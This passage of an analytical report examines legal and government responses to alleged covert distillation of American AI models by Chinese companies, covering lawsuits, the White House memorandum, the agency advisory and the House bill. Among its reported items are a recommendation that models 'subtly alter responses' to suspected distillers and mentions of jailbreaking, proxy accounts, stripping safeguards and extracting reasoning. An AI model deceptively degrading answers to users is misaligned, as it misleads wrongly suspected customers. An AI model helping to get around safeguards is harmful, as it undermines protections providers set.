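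### Fraudulent accounts and computer misuse

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access granted. Some courts used to apply it to people who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person with valid access does not break the law merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. A customer who honestly opened an account and trained a model on the answers would therefore not break this law.

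The campaigns Anthropic describes are different because the accused companies allegedly had no valid access. Anthropic says the operators used false identities and came back after bans. Coming back after a ban matters because of an earlier ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures kept collecting data from Facebook after a letter told it to stop, and changed internet addresses to evade blocks. The appeals court found that its access after the letter was unauthorised.

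hiQ won its early rulings under the same law because the LinkedIn profiles were open to anyone without a password. Claude's API requires an account, so Anthropic's position is closer to Facebook's. It would be stronger still if Anthropic had written directly to the company and told it to stop.

The weak point is again proving who was responsible. If a reseller opened the accounts and Alibaba only bought access, Anthropic would have to show that Alibaba knew about or directed the fraud. The law also concerns only the access, so it would not settle whether Alibaba may keep a model trained on what it collected.

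### The charge of inconsistency

The companies that object to distillation trained their own models on text from billions of web pages, mostly without asking permission, and they argue that this is fair use when authors and publishers sue them. Sony and Warner recently sued Anthropic over its use of music, according to The A.V. Club's *Sony and Warner Music finally generate an Anthropic lawsuit*, and Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* describes similar claims against the companies behind Grok. Henderson and Lemley call it "an uncomfortable asymmetry" for providers to use the world's text freely while controlling the use of their own models' text.

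The companies reply that a distiller uses their computers and investment to build a direct rival, after promising not to. That objection is legally consistent with claiming fair use for their own training on books. Fair use is a defence to a copyright claim, so a customer who breaks a promise can't rely on it unless copyright law overrides the promise. An author whose book ended up in a training set never sold the developer access on agreed terms, so the author has no such promise to enforce.

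The reply is weaker where the companies ignored other people's terms. Henderson and Lemley cite reports that OpenAI trained on YouTube videos despite YouTube's rules. Google, which owns YouTube, had not sued. Henderson and Lemley suggest that AI companies avoid suing over terms of service because a ruling that strengthened those terms would expose them to claims over their own scraping.

In June 2025, in a copyright suit that book authors brought against Anthropic, Judge Alsup, who also heard the Bright Data case, ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled. If how a company obtained text matters as much as what it did with it, Anthropic has a fair complaint about false accounts. The same ruling gives it much less reason to object to the training itself.

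### What companies do in practice

Many developers have trained on competitors' outputs despite terms that forbid it. Henderson and Lemley list public datasets built from GPT-4 and other commercial models. They also mention a news report that a prominent researcher left Google because it had trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which Google denied. Companies that buy training examples may also be training on competitors' outputs, since a vendor may use several providers' models to write the examples.

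Elon Musk gave the most direct evidence of the practice in 2026, during the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. Asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he first said that AI companies generally did this, then answered "partly". His sworn admission is better evidence than any comparison of Grok's prose with ChatGPT's, though it did not establish how much OpenAI text xAI used or how much that text helped.

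According to *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, told researchers not to train on competitors' outputs and accepted that progress would be slower. Several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distillation have since overtaken ByteDance. Anthropic's September 2026 report does not name ByteDance.

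The ban may have been less complete than this account suggests. In December 2023 The Verge reported that ByteDance had used OpenAI's technology while developing its own model, and OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account. ByteDance said it had removed the GPT-generated data from its training set around the middle of that year, which would fit a ban introduced partway through 2023. ByteDance's lag behind the accused companies is also weak evidence of how much distillation helps, since companies differ in many other ways.

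The terms still apply even if breaking them is common practice. Both Anthropic and OpenAI state that failing to enforce a clause does not waive it. A defendant could still point to a provider's own conduct, because a judge has some discretion over whether to grant an injunction and may be less willing to help a company that has done the same thing to others.

### What stylistic evidence could do in a dispute

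Henderson and Lemley, publishing in 2025, knew of no model developer that had sued for money or an injunction to enforce terms like these. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google against a company it accused of distillation was widely known. The public responses had been account bans, reports and complaints to government. The terms send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so there could be claims the public has not heard about.

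Stylistic evidence would be most useful at the start of a dispute. Anthropic's business terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. If the style of a customer's new model strongly matched Claude's, Anthropic would have good reason to make such a request, although the clause gives it no clear right to inspect training data.

In an American lawsuit, the claimant must state facts that make its claim plausible before it reaches discovery, the stage when it can demand relevant documents from the other side. A SCOUT result pointing to Claude, together with account records, could help a claim reach that stage. The claimant could then ask for the list of fine-tuning datasets, contracts with data vendors and logs of requests to other companies' models.

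These records could establish where a model's training data came from, which its writing style cannot do. For DR Tulu, the Allen Institute's research model, only the documentation and code showed how Claude's text had probably entered the training data.

At trial, the claimant would have to show that a breach was more likely than not. Suppose a test makes it 90% likely that a model trained on Claude's text, and half the companies that train on such text got it from public datasets or vendors without breaking any promise. The probability of a breach is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, and the claim fails. If account records made it 90% likely that a company training on the text had broken a promise to get it, the probability of a breach would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Without such records, a more accurate test of style could never raise the probability above 50%, because it doesn't show how the company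 got the text.

The judge might also exclude the test. Federal judges consider whether an expert's method has been tested, how often it errs and whether other specialists accept it. SCOUT's rate of false accusations depended on one of its settings, so the opposing lawyer would ask who chose that setting and when. The lawyer would also ask whether anyone had tried the method on a model as large as the defendant's. A planted watermark would be easier to defend because its false-alarm rate can be calculated.

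If the defendant is in China, the demand for records may fail, because the country's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give locally stored data to foreign courts without official approval. An American judge can penalise a defendant that withholds documents, even by treating disputed facts as proved, but the penalty matters only to a company with business or assets that the court can reach.

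## Government measures

A lawsuit can do little against a company in China, so the American developers took their complaints to Washington. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had already told Fox News in January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, added a security argument in *Adversarial Distillation*, writing that a distiller can reproduce a model's main abilities without its safety measures. A breach of Anthropic's terms is a private matter, but a Chinese model with Claude's hacking skills and no safeguards would worry the government however its developers obtained the training text.

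Members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill on April 15, The Next Web reports, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The White House issued a memorandum on April 23, three weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping.

### The April memorandum

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models* to the heads of federal departments. It concerns foreign campaigns, mainly from China, that extract abilities from American models on an industrial scale. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes Kratsios on two methods that a laboratory does not use when distilling its own model: "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" that hide who is asking, and jailbreaking, which means wording prompts to get around a model's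 restrictions.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, Kratsios wrote that distilled models do not fully replicate the originals but perform comparably on select benchmarks at lower cost. He added that distillers can remove security protocols and the mechanisms meant to keep answers neutral and truthful.

The memorandum commits the government to telling American AI companies who is distilling their models and how, helping the companies coordinate with one another, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The last commitment specifies no penalty. Companies remain responsible for detecting and blocking distillers, and none of the commitments requires them to do more, such as checking who their customers are. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS,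 recommends adding specific accountability mechanisms and addressing the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

Kratsios named no companies in the memorandum, Defense One (2026) reported. The next day, the State Department sent a cable telling American diplomats to raise the issue abroad. According to GMA Network, the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February. In June, a presidential memorandum directed the defense secretary and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), among others, to work with companies on preventing the theft or copying of advanced models, according to Government Executive (2026).

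### Toner's testimony

The day before the White House acted, Toner told the Senate Judiciary Committee that strong evidence showed Chinese companies were distilling American models. She thought they did benefit, though by an unknown amount, and that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up with American companies. She said that Chinese engineers are themselves innovative and that American companies have other secrets to lose. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips.

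Toner therefore warned against measures aimed only at distillation. They could push companies to adopt restrictions that flag honest customers, or take staff away from detecting Chinese cyberattacks. She asked the Justice Department to clarify how far companies may cooperate on defence. She also asked the FBI and intelligence agencies to look for emails, messages and memos in which Chinese companies planned distillation. Such documents could show what a company did with the text after collecting it, the main thing missing from the providers' account records.

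### Open models and covert distillation

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July forced the administration to specify what it objected to. Businesses liked the model because it was cheap and open-weight, and a general attack on Chinese open-weight models would also have hurt the Americans who use them. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, but defended legitimate distillation as part of open innovation and condemned only the "large-scale, covert" kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and export restrictions would be "on the table" for companies that engaged in the covert kind.

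The distinction is sensible, but, as with the providers' own terms, nobody can apply it by examining the finished model.

### The September advisory

The government made its most detailed accusations on September 8, in a joint advisory by the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". StepFun is not among the seven companies in Anthropic's September report, so the agencies probably had sources besides Anthropic.

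They wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That claim goes well beyond what Toner had found in public evidence, and the scale of the campaigns does not establish it. DeepSeek fine-tuned its six distilled models on about 4.3 billion tokens, so a few billion tokens can matter a great deal in fine-tuning, but pretraining uses trillions. A company could rely on American models for its fine-tuning data and still do most of the development work itself.

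The entry on DeepSeek also contains a dating error. The agencies state that the company distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. DeepSeek released further versions of V3 later that year, so the agencies may have merged two periods. Still, the mistake is a reason for caution about the claims that outsiders can't check.

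The agencies repeated the charge that Moonshot trained K3 on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic's report points to its Opus models. Their entry on Moonshot gives only the names of models and skills, without supporting records. It also lists GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have run on its own computers without false accounts.

The agencies recommended that American companies watch for suspicious accounts and prompts, share what they find, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Altering responses harms wrongly suspected customers in the same way as the antidistillation methods described earlier. The agencies also reported that distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

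### What each measure requires

| Measure | Position by early December 2026 | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information with and among companies | In use, but limited by antitrust worries | Nothing about any one company |
| Checking customers' identities | Up to the companies | Nothing |
| Licences for Chinese use of advanced American chips in other countries | In force since November 19 | That the rule covers the user and the computing power, whether or not the user distilled anything |
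| Entity List | No listing over distillation reported by mid-October | Reasonable cause to believe that a company acts against American security or foreign policy interests |
| Financial sanctions | Threatened in July | A foreign threat serious enough for the president to declare an emergency |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved by a House committee, not law | A government finding that the company carried out extraction attacks |

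The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. The department can list an organisation on "reasonable cause", a lower standard than a civil court's "more likely than not", and the evidence can stay classified. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) noted in mid-October that the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation. It had listed Zhipu in January 2025, but for helping China's military. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude in mid-2026, so a listing alone may not prevent distillation.

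Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes how the House bill would require findings against each company before any penalty. Within 180 days, the executive branch would determine which foreign companies had carried out extraction attacks and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. It would put the attackers on a public list and report to Congress, with annual updates for three years. A committee of officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze their assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

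Sun Media, a Taiwanese news outlet, reported in July that some experts think the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change at will and that may not be enforceable. They would prefer a definition that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction. They also worry that the public list could be based on the accusing companies' own disclosures, and want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each name. These objections seem sound. A definition based on fraud would match the conduct Anthropic describes and would leave out a developer who unknowingly bought a dataset containing Claude's answers.

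Congress could attach the distillation bill to the annual defense authorisation act. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A month later Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a milder proposal from October for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance for companies.

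Sharing information about distillation requires no new penalties, but companies need assurance that it is legal. Distillers spread requests across several providers and resellers, so no single company sees a whole campaign. Toner had heard privately that companies' lawyers advise them to limit what they exchange in case it counts as collusion between competitors. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not block the sharing of cybersecurity information. The Law Reform Institute, where the Just Security article's author works, has asked both agencies for similar guidance on distillation.

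Identity checks can also fail, because a proxy service can pass every check and then resell its access. A March paper from IAPS argues that no single company can solve this problem. Anthropic has instead made its models harder to exploit. In October it stopped customers from altering conversation history to extract reasoning, according to Zhou.

These measures require proof of conduct, such as who opened the accounts and what they asked for. None requires evidence that a student model's writing resembles its teacher's, so officials could penalise a company whose model bore no resemblance to Claude. As in a lawsuit, an attribution test like SCOUT could at most prompt or support an investigation.

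### China's reply

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander" (PC Gamer) and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property (TechRadar). In May a centre at Fudan University (2026) described distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that American laboratories were presenting as theft and a security threat. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) followed Bessent's remarks in July, and the Ministry of Commerce's reply to the September advisory was similar.

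### How much is at stake

The argument that distillation removes safeguards is partly right. A student model can learn its teacher's refusals, as ChatGPT's early imitators did, but it will see few of them if its developer collects only programming answers. Filters that a provider runs outside its model do not transfer at all. If the student is open-weight, anyone can also train away the refusals it did learn. How dangerous this is depends on the student's abilities. Axios reported that in July the British and American government testing institutes found K3's hacking skills significantly below those of other leading models.

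The second worry is that distillation weakens export controls on chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil, just as AI may begin to speed up its own development. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs. Distillation saves computing power during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but developers still need chips for pretraining.

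*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November date for a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. If so, distillation was contributing something that Z.AI could not quickly replace. This is the best public evidence of a sizeable effect, though it comes from one anonymous source and the company released a smaller model the same week. Moonshot still needed chips, whatever it had gained from Claude. In late November, it expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power.

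Sokhansanj, writing for Lawfare, asks policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions. Others fear that a loose definition could harm open research, since academics routinely distil commercial models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report of November 20 that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and sanctions on the developers could disrupt products built on those models.

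The same report, which has a classified annex, concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. In July Nathan Lambert, the OLMo developer who doubted that distillation explained K3's strength, contrasted the public evidence with the classified evidence that officials may hold. Officials and skeptics may therefore be judging different evidence. The annual reports that the House bill requires could make some of it public, including how much each company's models depend on distillation, but only if officials publish enough for outsiders to check.
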